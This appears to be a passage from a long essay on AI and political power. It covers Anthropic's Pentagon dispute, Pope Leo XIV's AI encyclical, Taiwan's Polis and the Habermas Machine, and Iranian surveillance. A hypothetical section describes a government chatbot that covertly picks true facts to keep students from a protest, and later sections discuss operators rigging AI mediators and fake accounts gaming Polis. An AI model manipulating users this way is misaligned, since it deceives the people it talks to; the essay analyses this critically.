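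Michael said that by June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers and was installing OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini on classified networks with little disruption. The Pentagon could keep using Claude during the move, so Anthropic's refusal never left it without a model.

Soldiers who refuse an order can stop a coup because a general cannot quickly find another army. An AI supplier is easier to replace. If four companies could each do the job, and each independently had an even chance of refusing, all four would refuse only one time in 16. Punishing the first company to refuse makes the others less likely to follow, the opposite of how protest spreads in Kuran's theory. An agency could also download an open model and run it on its own computers, where no supplier could monitor its use.

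Refusal would be a stronger check if one company were far ahead of the rest, but that company's own power would then be more worrying. It would also be stronger if employees acted across the industry. thezvi argued in *Anthropic and the Department of War* that Anthropic could not give in without losing the trust of its customers and perhaps much of its staff. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, but their companies' models still went onto the classified networks.

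Anthropic's refusal led to a public argument about the government buying Americans' data. The company could publish its reasons and sue, which a Chinese supplier could not safely do. But the refusal did not change the rules on buying that data, and only Congress or the courts can tighten them for every agency and supplier at once.

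## The papal encyclical of 2026: truth and communication as common goods

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, one company decided what its AI would do for a government. Pope Leo XIV argues in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) that a few people should not settle such questions alone, however good their values are. The document is an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, addressed to everyone "of goodwill" as well as to Catholics. He signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on the rights of industrial workers, and presented it at the Vatican ten days later.

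Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat on the panel at the launch. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the invitation had already drawn criticism because the Vatican seemed to be endorsing the company. According to Fudan University's *Pope Leo XIV’s First AI Encyclical* (2026), Olah told the audience that every leading AI company works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. The pope holds a similar view, though a company also benefits from expressing it alongside the pope.

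Leo XIV thinks human dignity comes from God's love, but most of his political conclusions need only the premise that all people count equally and have rights that no government may take away. Mathias Risse, a secular philosopher of human rights at Harvard, reaches many of the same conclusions from that premise.

### The common good and subsidiarity

The encyclical defines the common good as the sum of the social conditions that let people, as groups and as individuals, reach their fulfilment more fully and easily. This definition comes from the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops in the 1960s. Leo XIV adds that the common good is more than the total of everyone's private benefits. Honest courts, for example, protect even people who never use them, and nobody could create that protection alone.

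The common good is also different from the interest of a majority. Suppose a government makes nine million people richer by imprisoning one million. The net benefit might be positive, but the prisoners have lost the conditions they need to flourish, so the policy does not serve the common good.

But any ruler can use the phrase. The Chinese government defended mass detention in Xinjiang as protection against terrorism, and it requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Others can easily adopt the encyclical's vocabulary too, as the commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai shows. The Fudan researchers praise the pope's human-centred language and his warnings about concentrated corporate power. They mention "technological authoritarianism" once, without applying it to any government, and leave out what he writes about democracy, totalitarianism and self-censorship.

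The encyclical's main protection against this is subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong to the smallest community able to make them. Pius XI set it out systematically in 1931, the year Mussolini's government dissolved Catholic youth groups. Under this principle, higher authorities should help and coordinate the work of individuals, families, associations and local communities, and step in only where these cannot cope. A claim to serve the common good therefore raises a factual question about whether the people affected took part in the decision and could have changed it, neither of which was true in Xinjiang.

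A ruler can imitate subsidiarity as well. The Austrian chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss shut down parliament in 1933 and later presented an authoritarian constitution as an application of Pius XI's encyclical. In China, grid workers and neighbourhood committees work close to the people they deal with, but they serve the authorities above them. Small bodies protect people only if they answer to their own members and are free to disagree with the government. Leo XIV seems to recognise this problem, since he wants participation in the Church's own councils to be "genuine, rather than merely nominal".

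The pope is less convincing about who holds power. He writes that the highest level in the digital world "is not the State" but the large technology companies. Rowlands (2026), a theologian who spoke at the launch, likewise described a few wealthy private actors as a possible "new imperium". This description fits Silicon Valley much better than Xinjiang or Moscow, where the police control the databases. Decode39's *Is China the elephant in the room of Pope's AI doctrine?* points out that the encyclical's standards are hardest to apply where independent oversight is missing by design.

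The pope never names China in this context. Risse thinks the omission makes the document less morally clear, and suggests that the Church's negotiations with Beijing may explain it. New Lines Magazine praises the pope as one of the few public figures whom authoritarian leaders have not cowed, but that is difficult to reconcile with his silence about China, the largest authoritarian state.

### AI's values and everyone's data

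AI developers use "alignment" to mean making a system act on human values. In paragraph 107, Leo XIV objects that making AI more moral is not enough if only a few people decide what counts as moral. He says people must also be able to discuss the values openly and judge them by shared standards of justice. Otherwise, the values of whoever controls the AI will become part of everyone's surroundings without anyone's agreement.

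By the standard of China's official test questions, for example, a model that refuses to explain how to plan a peaceful demonstration is very well aligned with its regulator. Anthropic's limits on surveillance may reflect much better values, but the public did not choose those either. Risse agrees that control over an AI system's values is a political question. He sees the same danger in President Trump's order against "woke AI", which he says used the language of neutrality to impose an ideology.

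Open discussion could still produce bad values, since a majority might want AI to monitor an unpopular minority. The shared standards of justice are supposed to prevent this, but the encyclical does not establish who would apply them.

In paragraph 108, Leo XIV calls data "the product of many contributors". Data on one person's journeys is of little use to a company, but data on the journeys of ten million people can be used to train a system that predicts where crowds will gather. Because so many people contribute to the value of data, he thinks private owners should not have sole control of it, and suggests managing it as a shared good. Risse reached a similar view in a 2023 book, and criticises American law for treating data as a private commodity.

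A government could easily turn this into a claim that it should hold everyone's data. Police in Ürümqi already had biometric records from a public health programme. A later paragraph of the encyclical partly guards against that by asking that people recover the ability to decide who uses their data and for whose benefit. But individual and shared control can conflict. If any patient can withdraw a medical record, the common collection may become less useful, but if a committee can overrule the patient, the patient has lost control. The pope recommends thinking "creatively" about this conflict but does not propose a way to settle it.

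In paragraph 110 the pope asks for the "disarming" of AI. He means ending the race for military, commercial and political dominance, and rejecting the idea that technical power brings a right to govern. He does not want people to give up the technology. The principle is hard to dispute, but a company or country that left the race on its own might hand the lead to a less scrupulous rival.

Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* credits the encyclical with good advice on mass surveillance but calls it dated because it never discusses artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task). This is a serious omission in an argument about concentrated power, since such AI could let a small group rule without many willing helpers.

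### Truth and the slide into totalitarianism

Truth is a common good, much like an honest court. People can share a fact without using it up, but keeping facts available takes reporters, archives, laboratories and a lot of trust. Leo XIV writes in paragraph 132 that establishing facts requires checking, comparison of sources, responsible argument and honest exchange between people who trust one another. He adds that truthful information "does not arise from centralized or automated control".

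Paragraphs 133 and 134 warn that indifference to truth leads "slowly but surely" to totalitarianism. Citizens need to care about what is true to judge a government by what it has done. Once they care only about what is useful or effective, people with money and technology can decide what everyone else accepts as true.

The encyclical quotes Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. Arendt held that the ideal subject of totalitarian rule was someone who could no longer distinguish fact from fiction, or true from false, rather than a convinced Nazi or Communist. She explained this partly by loneliness. People check their own experience against that of others, so a person cut off from others can lose contact with reality.

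Arendt returned to the subject in *Truth and Politics* (1967). If every copy of a mathematical proof disappeared, somebody could work it out again, but nobody could deduce by reasoning alone that Leon Trotsky helped lead the Russian Revolution. Soviet histories left Trotsky out, and if they had been the only records, the fact might have been lost for good. Arendt thought constant lying destroys people's sense of direction in the real world more than it makes them believe the lies. A Chinese chatbot that leaves out the Tiananmen massacre threatens the same kind of fact, although people abroad have so far kept the records.

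The encyclical's "slowly but surely" goes further than Arendt's argument. Arendt was describing what totalitarian movements do to people, which does not show that every society indifferent to truth will become totalitarian. Politicians in many elected governments lie, and many authoritarian rulers are content with outward obedience. People under such rulers often know what is true. The Chinese users who invent code words to evade censors can still tell fact from fiction, but they are afraid to state the facts openly. Indifference to truth probably makes it easier for a ruler to escape blame, but authoritarian rulers also rely heavily on police and prisons.

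### Who decides what is true?

Someone has to settle disputed facts, and a government that defends truth as a common good may want to do so itself. The Catholic Herald (2025) argues that the state should help its people "to speak in truth", though it would not leave the regulation of speech entirely to a secular state. Leo XIV himself writes that a just society combats misinformation, which an official could cite to justify licensing newspapers.

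Catholic World Report's *How not to limit free speech* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar beliefs. It accepts that nobody has a right to spread error as such, but supports a presumption in favour of free expression because people find truth through argument and censors may suppress something true by mistake. Libertarians reach a similar position without relying on theology. Rice (2026), in *The Misinformation Challenge*, criticises calls for new institutions to determine and enforce the truth. The Cato Institute's *Misleading Panic over Misinformation* prefers decentralised moderation and more user control, and maintains that serious misinformation is a small share of online content and mostly reaches people already inclined to believe it.

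The pope's position is closer to theirs than it may look. He believes in objective moral truths that conscience must accept, which many non-believers will reject, but he also writes that the Church has no "monopoly on truth". If truth were whatever the authorities declared, nobody could say that they were wrong, so a person can believe firmly in objective truth and still deny that any office should have the power to enforce it.

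Courts, election officials and health agencies still have to decide some facts to act. They can do so without central control of the truth if they publish their reasons, let others check the evidence, and allow appeals. For example, a court that has to decide whether an exam paper leaked can still let a newspaper argue that the court got it wrong.

The encyclical's strongest evidence against censorship is the Church's own history. In the fifteenth century, popes authorised the enslavement of "infidels" in some cases. Leo XIV dates the Church's formal and universal condemnation of slavery to Leo XIII in the nineteenth century, and asks pardon for the delay. He also thanks journalists who exposed abuse within the Church. The Church sincerely believed it was guarding the truth, yet it was wrong about slavery for centuries, and outsiders had to expose some of its crimes.

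The admission makes the pope's argument more believable, but does not show that the Church has changed how it handles criticism. He promises transparency and regular evaluation of how its ministers exercise their responsibilities. In *A Magnanimous Note of Gratitude to Pope Leo XIV*, the traditionalist Catholic website OnePeterFive complains that traditionalists have no part in that evaluation yet. The Church also has no independent court that could overrule a pope. By the standard the encyclical sets for technology companies, the good intentions of the Church's leaders are not enough.

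### Genuine communication

A chatbot can offer advice, sympathy and declarations of love. In paragraph 100, Leo XIV accepts that this is sometimes helpful, but writes that simulated words build only the appearance of a relationship. His main worry is that users will gradually stop wanting human company, not that they will mistake the machine for a person. If Arendt was right about loneliness, this would also have political consequences, though the encyclical offers no evidence that chatbots make people lonelier.

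It is also a reason to focus on the people who run the machine. When a ministry answers citizens through a chatbot, the ministry is the other party to the conversation, and the chatbot is more like a letter or an interpreter. Whether the exchange is genuine depends on what the ministry is trying to do.

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which people talk to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which they talk to get a result from the listener.

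In one of his examples, a professor asks a student in a seminar to fetch a glass of water. The student can challenge the truth of something the request assumes, by objecting that the nearest tap is too far away. The student can also challenge the rightness of the request, by saying that professors have no right to send students on errands, or its sincerity, by saying that this professor only wants to humiliate someone. A speaker who wants to reach an understanding has to be ready to answer all three challenges with reasons, and to give way if those reasons are poor.

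Strategic talk may be open, as when a robber makes a threat or a trader haggles. It may also be hidden, in which case it works only while the listener misunderstands its purpose. A practical test of manipulation is therefore whether the message would still work if the speaker announced that purpose.

The pope writes of honest exchange, of listening and taking time for others, and of the power to influence people without their full awareness. He does not mention Habermas or define genuine communication in a sentence, but his remarks and Habermas's distinction together yield a fairly exact definition. Genuine communication is exchange in which people seek to understand each other and the truth, can answer back, and do not covertly steer one another. An honest speech on the radio falls short because listeners cannot reply. A skilled police interrogator listens closely and allows replies, but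 also falls short because the aim is a confession.

Habermas holds that a moral rule is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a free discussion, while Pope Leo XIV believes that moral truths exist before any discussion starts. The definition fits either view, because both require people to be free to give reasons and object.

### A truthful chatbot that calms a protest

Suppose a government expects a march over a leaked exam. It offers students a chatbot that never lies, but instructs it to pick the true statements most likely to keep them at home. When a student asks about the march, the chatbot replies that the ministry has opened an inquiry, that rain is likely, and that several people were hurt at the last march.

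The chatbot's statements are accurate, but the conversation is not genuine. The chatbot appears to be informing the student, while its purpose is to reduce the crowd, and many students would distrust it if it disclosed this at the start. They can type objections, but nobody at the ministry has to consider them. The chatbot may not work very well, since covert argument moved opinion little in the eight-week chatbot experiment, but it is manipulation even if it fails.

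If the chatbot instead stated who runs it and why, linked to the organisers' case for marching, and sent complaints to a named official who had to reply, it would be much closer to genuine communication, even though the ministry would still hope to keep people calm that weekend. Calming people is not wrong in itself. If a false rumour spread that the police had shot somebody, an open and truthful correction could save lives.

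Even with disclosure, the chatbot talks to 100,000 students separately, so each of them learns about the inquiry and the weather but not how many others are angry. In Kuran's theory of protest, that ignorance keeps people at home. Every conversation could satisfy the definition while the chatbot replaced conversations students would otherwise have had with each other. The definition therefore has to apply to the whole network of communication, and students must be able to reach one another without going through the ministry.

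The march is mostly strategic, since the students want to pressure a minister, but they are doing so openly. It would be a bad use of Habermas to tell people whom the government has ignored that they may only submit calm arguments, because pressure sometimes makes officials start listening.

### What the encyclical proposes

Leo XIV calls his programme an "ecology of communication" (paragraph 137), in which many people and institutions would maintain the public exchange of information and none would own it. He also warns that a system can control people without forbidding anything, by collecting traces of their movements, purchases and relationships, predicting what they will do, and selecting which opinions others see (paragraph 171). People who know this may start to censor themselves. His main measures are listed below, beside practices they would address.

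| Measure | What it would require | A practice it would address |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent content selection | Platforms explain how they choose what people see, and protect personal data | Leaving a post online but ranking it so low that hardly anyone finds it |
| Serious journalism and debate | Reporters and public forums put checking and argument before quick reactions | Removing news of protests from Douyin |
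| Intermediary bodies | Associations, universities and local communities help to make the rules | Letting one company or ministry choose an AI system's values |
| Education | Pupils learn to check facts, recognise manipulation and decide when not to use AI | Leaving the Tiananmen massacre out of a chatbot's answers |
| Rights of appeal | People can understand and contest a decision, and somebody answers for it | Detaining people in Xinjiang on suspicions that officials could not rule out |
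| Limits on intrusive tools | Clear rules keep surveillance in proportion to its purpose | Using face recognition to stop known protesters in the Moscow metro |

The list is sensible but general. Risse complains that it doesn't say which bodies would have which powers or who would supervise them. Leo XIII had at least endorsed trade unions as a concrete answer to the power of factory owners. Risse suggests that Leo XIV could have backed something like the European Union's AI law, or international institutions with real authority over AI.

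For comparison, Risse describes proposals by Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, who wants to make the heads of social media companies personally liable for harm and to end anonymity by linking every account to a digital identity. These proposals are more specific, but ending anonymity could be disastrous under an authoritarian government, since the police would have the name of the first person to call for a protest. Institutional proposals should also be judged by what the next government could do with them, a test that neither Risse nor the pope applies. Independent newspapers and associations pass this test better than a national register of accounts. Some software for public deliberation might too, if citizens could inspect how it worked.

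### Conversation and the police

None of these measures would free a prisoner in Xinjiang today, because a right of appeal needs a court that the police obey and transparency rules need a regulator willing to enforce them. The encyclical is therefore more useful for preventing authoritarian practices in countries that still have such courts and regulators than for removing an authoritarian ruler elsewhere.

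In a passage on war and peace, Leo XIV asks for a "healthy realism", which means starting from people's interests, fears and power, and then seeking credible institutions and verifiable guarantees. He does not apply this approach to a government that uses its police against its own citizens, where the stronger side may see no reason to negotiate.

Poland's history is better evidence on that question than anything in the encyclical. When John Paul II, the first Polish pope, visited in June 1979, millions of people gathered and could see how many they were. The following year workers founded Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had about ten million members. In December 1981 the communist government declared martial law and interned thousands of people, and it later banned the union. Open conversation had not stopped the police, but Solidarity survived underground with help from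 parishes and illegal newspapers. In 1989 the government negotiated with it and then lost an election to it. By then the Soviet Union was no longer willing to send troops, which probably mattered at least as much.

Protesters can also talk to the enforcers, who have neighbours and families and may share their complaints. In August 1991, civilians surrounded the tanks of some of the Soviet officers who held back, and argued with their soldiers. A ruler with autonomous weapons would not have to worry about protesters persuading the soldiers. The encyclical insists that any decision to use lethal force stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Its reason is moral responsibility, but the rule would also ensure that protesters could still appeal to the people deciding whether to use force.

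## Taiwan's Polis and the Habermas Machine: software for public deliberation

Deliberation software lets many people discuss a public question and find where they agree. Polis, which Taiwan has used in making policy since 2015, counts votes on short statements that participants write. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to write statements that a whole group can accept. Both could help with the open exchange that Leo XIV recommends, but they also give whoever runs them a detailed record of what people think.

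### How Polis scores agreement

Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, traces the design of Polis to the communication problems of protesters in Iran in 2009 and 2010 and at Occupy Wall Street in 2011. According to the paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), an organiser starts a conversation by asking a question and supplying a few statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of their own but cannot reply to anyone else's, which makes it hard to start a quarrel or drag the conversation off topic.

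The software groups people by how they vote, without analysing the wording of the statements. It builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. If someone has not seen a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike appear close together, and divides everyone on the map into two to five groups.

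To find statements that appeal across groups, Polis calculates for each group

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiplies the results together. The added 1 and 2 give a group that has not voted yet a value of one half, and stop one or two votes from producing an extreme score. Suppose everyone in a group of 90 and a group of 10 votes on two statements.

| | Agree in group of 90 | Agree in group of 10 | Total who agree | Polis score |
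|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 81 | 2 | 83 | 82/92 × 3/12 ≈ 0.22 |
| Statement B | 63 | 7 | 70 | 64/92 × 8/12 ≈ 0.46 |

A straight vote would favour A, but Polis ranks B higher because most people in both groups accept it. The small group has as much influence on the score as the large one. This protects minorities, but it also makes the ranking depend heavily on how the software divides people into groups.

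That division is somewhat arbitrary. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that the mapping technique was not designed for this kind of data, and questions whether the grouping method is a sound choice for deliberation. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. The software must report between two and five groups, so it would split even a united public. Each calculation also starts from the previous one, so nobody can reproduce the reported groups from the final votes alone. Gelauff advises organisers to reanalyse the votes themselves after a conversation closes.

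### Uber and the taxi drivers

In 2014 students and activists occupied Taiwan's parliament to stop a trade agreement with China. The government responded to the protests, known as the Sunflower Movement, partly by working with civic-minded programmers on a new consultation process called vTaiwan. In 2015 vTaiwan's organizers used Polis to ask how the country should regulate Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis.

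Close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed about half as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The participants split into a group that favoured Uber and one that opposed it, but large majorities of both wanted insurance for passengers, fair regulation and safe rides. The wording of a statement strongly affected whether people agreed with it. Uber's opponents tended to disagree that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but accepted that taxi services could improve.

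After the online vote, vTaiwan held a broadcast meeting with officials and experts, then another with the people most affected. The government was supposed to act on each point of agreement or explain why it could not. In 2016 the transport ministry created a class of taxi that passengers could book by app. Polis had helped people agree on what the rules should achieve, but Uber and the government still disagreed on how to apply them. Parliament raised the fines for unlicensed services, and Uber suspended its service for two months in early 2017 before returning with licensed rental-car companies.

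The software also could not make officials listen. In *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (Horton, 2018), Beth Noveck, who directed a governance research centre at New York University, said that most such projects do not bind governments and so struggle to gain credibility with citizens, though she considered Taiwan's far more institutionalised. A duty to explain a refusal is useful where journalists and opposition parties will attack a bad explanation, but it would achieve little where the government controls the newspapers.

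### The 2024 assembly and the fraud law

By 2024 fraudsters were using deepfakes, realistic AI-generated pictures and videos, to impersonate well-known people in online advertisements. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, wanted a response that did not rely on top-down censorship. On 23 March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online assembly, using a platform from Stanford University rather than Polis. According to the ministry's *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, received 1,760 valid replies, and chose people to match the population by age, sex and region. The 447 participants met in 44 groups, and software managed their speaking time.

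Fewer than 1 per cent of the people contacted replied, and about 88 per cent of the participants had a college degree or higher, so Tang's later description of them as "statistically the same as the wider polity" is too generous. Tang also said that people "chimed in with their ideas", but the organisers had written the policy options in advance, and many of the options were already popular. After the discussion, support for large fines for platforms that misuse AI in ways that damage the accuracy of information fell by 4.4 percentage points to 85.5 per cent. The largest change was in support for requiring platforms to disclose their algorithms, which fell by 27.5 points to 55.6 per cent.

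In May the cabinet approved a fraud prevention bill and related amendments. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that foreign platforms would have to register with the government, appoint a legal representative in Taiwan and disclose who paid for their advertisements. Advertisers who used deepfakes of people would have to say so. Parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in July.

Tang says that the government "translated those ideas into law". The ministry says only that the results correspond to the draft, which is easier to defend because the cabinet might well have proposed similar rules anyway. The package also gave the police more surveillance powers, although none of the assembly's four main questions was about the police. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that parliament amended the act in December 2025 to let judges and prosecutors have banks flag accounts suspected of fraud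 and temporarily suspend related transactions. These powers may be reasonable, but the assembly is not evidence that the public chose them.

Tang also says impersonation scam advertisements fell by more than 94 per cent within a year of the act taking effect. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. That figure shows how large the problem was, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the law.

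### A language model as mediator

Polis can show that two groups accept the same statement, but someone has to come up with the statement first. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used AI to write such statements. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Habermas, whose account of people talking to reach an understanding inspired it.

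In a typical round, five people each spend five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model writes 16 draft group statements. A smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each of the five would rank the drafts, and the software counts these predicted rankings as votes to pick a winner. It repeats the process to produce several winning drafts, which the participants then rank themselves. They write criticisms of their favourite, the system drafts new versions in response, and the participants rank those too. The round takes about 15 minutes.

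The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. For the comparison with human mediators, the researchers randomly chose one person in each group of six to write statements, gave them brief training and promised them a bonus. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The AI's statements were somewhat longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and it shows little about how the system would compare with a professional who could talk to the group for an hour.

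The criticisms seem to have helped. Participants preferred the revised statements to the originals between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. In a further test, they also preferred revisions made with their criticisms to revisions made without them, so they were not just favouring the later statement.

Tessler and colleagues measured how divided a group was by the gap between the shares of people on each side of a question, with a larger gap meaning less division. If four out of five people agree and one disagrees, the gap is 60 percentage points. The gap grew by about eight points on average after groups used the system. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. There was no change when other participants only read one another's opinions, without a mediator.

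It is less clear that AI moved the groups closer together. An exploratory analysis found similar movement in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, so a good statement may have this effect whoever writes it. Opinions also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, even though the revised statements gave minority views slightly more weight than the minority's share of the group. The researchers looked for signs that people had simply followed a slant in the drafts and found none.

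An online assembly of 200 people representative of the British population produced similar results. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The system did not check facts, so a group that started with a shared false belief could easily have ended with a well-written statement of it.

### Agreement without conversation

Participants in these experiments each dealt privately with the mediator and never spoke to one another. This reduces social pressure but also prevents them from questioning each other or building trust. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the scholar Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the theory of Habermas, who did not want discussions steered towards consensus.

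*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) accepts the experimental results but calls them "underdetermined", meaning that they fit more than one explanation. The system is good at predicting which wording people will rank highly, but people may like a statement because it deals with their reasons or because it is vague enough to offend nobody. Tessler and colleagues found that outside judges rated the AI's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, which partly answers this objection, though a clear statement can still avoid the hardest part of a dispute.

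Later trials have tested related tools rather than repeating the whole experiment, with mixed results. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay (2025) assigned 1,475 people to 281 live groups that had to choose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Each member had some information that the others lacked. An AI facilitator got quieter members to contribute more, so groups shared more information, but neither AI nor human facilitators significantly improved the final decision.

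In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three had to divide money between charities. People felt about as satisfied and as heard with an AI facilitator as without one. This suggests that AI may add little to a small group that is getting on well. It does not contradict the Habermas Machine results, because these groups could already talk among themselves.

Field trials have been small, and participants in the two described here had little to lose. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried a tool that listened to a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability and spoke for people who were not there. The students said it raised points they had missed, but they found some of its contributions too general and worried about relying on AI to imagine other people's views. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in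 DC* reports that Washington, D.C. used another platform at a public meeting about the city government's use of AI.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further by presenting a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that mediators can already handle thousands of opinions, but participants still have to find time to read, write and come back. The proposal saves that time by removing the part of deliberation in which citizens learn from each other. The agents may not be accurate substitutes either. *The Deliberative Deficit* cites research in which standard language models were consistently worse than humans at matching the reasoning of participants in real deliberations.

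Many people may not want to take part in deliberation run by AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found them less willing to join it than deliberation run by humans. If those who distrust AI stay away, even a perfectly fair AI mediator will produce a statement that leaves out their views.

### Fear, fake participants and dishonest organisers

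All these systems depend on people saying what they think. Under a government that punishes dissent, a participant who suspects that the police can see the votes will agree that the mayor is doing well, and the software will report a consensus that does not exist. Kuran calls this kind of misreporting preference falsification, and no scoring formula can correct it.

The organiser can also decide what people may discuss. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators" who avoid removing statements on certain topics. A less benevolent official could delete every statement about detention but allow debate on safer topics such as bus routes. Participants might debate these sincerely and reach real agreement, and the government could publish the result as proof that it listens.

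Fake participants are a danger in democracies too, especially now that language models can write thousands of different, plausible statements. Gelauff excluded two conversations from the study because of doubts about the votes. Polis's protection for minorities may help an attacker. Suppose 20 fake accounts vote like the group of 10 in the earlier example, so the software places them in that group, and then they all reject statement B. B's support among all accounts falls only from 70 to 58 per cent, but its Polis score falls from 0.46 to 0.17.

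Taiwan's random text messages are a good defence against fake accounts, because nobody can volunteer 10,000 of them for an assembly that chooses its own members. Another defence is to check identities. Taiwan planned to make advertisers use digital signatures from an approved authority. Tang said in *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* that this would make it very difficult for one person to pose as 10,000. The same check could give the government a list of critics if it were applied to political discussion. Participants in the 2024 assembly leaned towards anonymous digital identities, one for each user. These could work if an independent body confirmed that each participant was a real person and the organiser never learned their names, but citizens would have to trust that body.

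People also need to trust whoever runs the software. Anyone can inspect the code of Polis and, when the organiser allows it, download the votes. The Habermas Machine is harder to check because it depends on a model's predictions of what people will like. If four of its 16 drafts would please a group almost equally, a dishonest operator could always return the one most favourable to the government. The participants would rank and criticise what they were shown without knowing what the other drafts said. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest showing people the predictions about them and letting them correct mistakes. They leave open who should train and run such a system, how to detect insincere opinions, and whether people would still take part in good faith if real political power were at stake.

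### What a government could do with the map

A map of opinion would be valuable to a ruler who normally hears only praise. Polis can show a government which policies people resent, how many resent them, and which complaints go together. The government could use this knowledge to govern better, or to make the smallest concession that would prevent protests.

The same calculations can help a ruler divide opponents. Besides the statements that unite groups, Polis finds those that best separate them, by comparing how likely people inside and outside a group are to vote a certain way. A government worried about an alliance between taxi drivers and Uber drivers could fill social media with claims that taxi drivers have bad manners. It could also use the ranking of shared opinions to decide what to censor, starting with the complaint that has the most support across all groups.

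If the organiser connects votes to identities, rulers could use the map for preventive repression. Polis lets people take part anonymously, but an organiser can also embed it in a website that already identifies its users. The police could then look up who wrote the statement that united the opposition. Removing names gives only limited protection, because a person's set of votes can be distinctive. Twenty statements with three possible answers allow about 3.5 billion different sets. Many people vote alike, but an official who knew how someone had voted on several statements might still be able to find that person's row and read their other votes.

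Consultation can also improve a government's reputation whether or not the government acts on the results. After the Taiwanese assembly, the share of participants who trusted the digital ministry rose by 9.2 percentage points to 68.2 per cent, and the share who thought their opinion mattered in their community rose by 17.3 points to 60.8 per cent. The ministry may have earned these gains, since a law followed. But the organisers measured them before parliament passed it, so a ruler who intended to ignore the participants might get much the same benefit, at least the first time.

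Polis can show participants the map while they vote, and finding out how many others object to a policy could set off the kind of protest Kuran describes. If a ministry keeps the map to itself, only the ministry learns how many people object. Opposition groups can run Polis on their own server instead, because the code is free, but people still need a way to reach it without the police finding out.

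## Iran: keeping people connected under surveillance and shutdowns

People in Iran can only reach a service such as Polis through a network that the state monitors and can cut off from the rest of the world. In 2026 the government cut it off for about three weeks during nationwide protests in January, and again for nearly three months after the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February.

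### Enforcing the veil

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022 a 22-year-old woman, Jina Mahsa Amini, died in police custody, and protests spread across the country. The UN later appointed investigators, who interviewed 287 victims, witnesses and others, although Iran answered only five of their 36 requests for information. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes how the state has since used technology to enforce the hair-covering law.

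The investigators obtained a copy of Nazer, a phone app for police and vetted members of the public. A user who sees an unveiled woman in a car enters the number plate, place and time. The app alerts the police and texts the car's registered owner a warning that the owner will lose the car if they ignore the message. In September 2024 an update extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

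Nothing in this process requires AI. Volunteers do the watching, which saves the state the cost of patrols, and a number plate is easier to look up than a face. But the plate identifies the car's owner, who may not have been in it, and a volunteer with a grudge could report any plate.

There is less evidence on cameras. In April 2024 the authorities flew drones over Tehran and southern Iran to look for unveiled women, and reportedly installed face recognition at the gate of a Tehran university. Cameras on major roads are probably also used to look for unveiled women, according to the Journal's *Iran increasingly electronically surveils women looking for headscarf violations, UN report warns*.

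The state also controls people through their phones. A plan from May 2024 gave the government access to private data, including bank and SIM card records. That September, the authorities deactivated the SIM cards of several journalists and activists, which also restricted their access to banking. They had to report to security agencies for interrogation to get their service back.

### How a shutdown works

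Most of Iran's international traffic passes through a state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. The National Information Network connects people to domestic banks, government services and Iranian apps. The state can therefore cut foreign connections while keeping domestic ones running, which makes a shutdown much less damaging to it.

There are two main ways to cut a country off from the internet. Networks announce which addresses they can deliver to, and other networks use these announcements to choose routes. In November 2019 many Iranian networks withdrew their announcements, so the rest of the world had no route to them. In 2026 most announcements continued, but equipment at the gateway discarded the traffic. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) found in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* that between 80 and 88 per cent of Iran's address blocks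 stayed announced, so monitoring the announcements alone would have shown little change.

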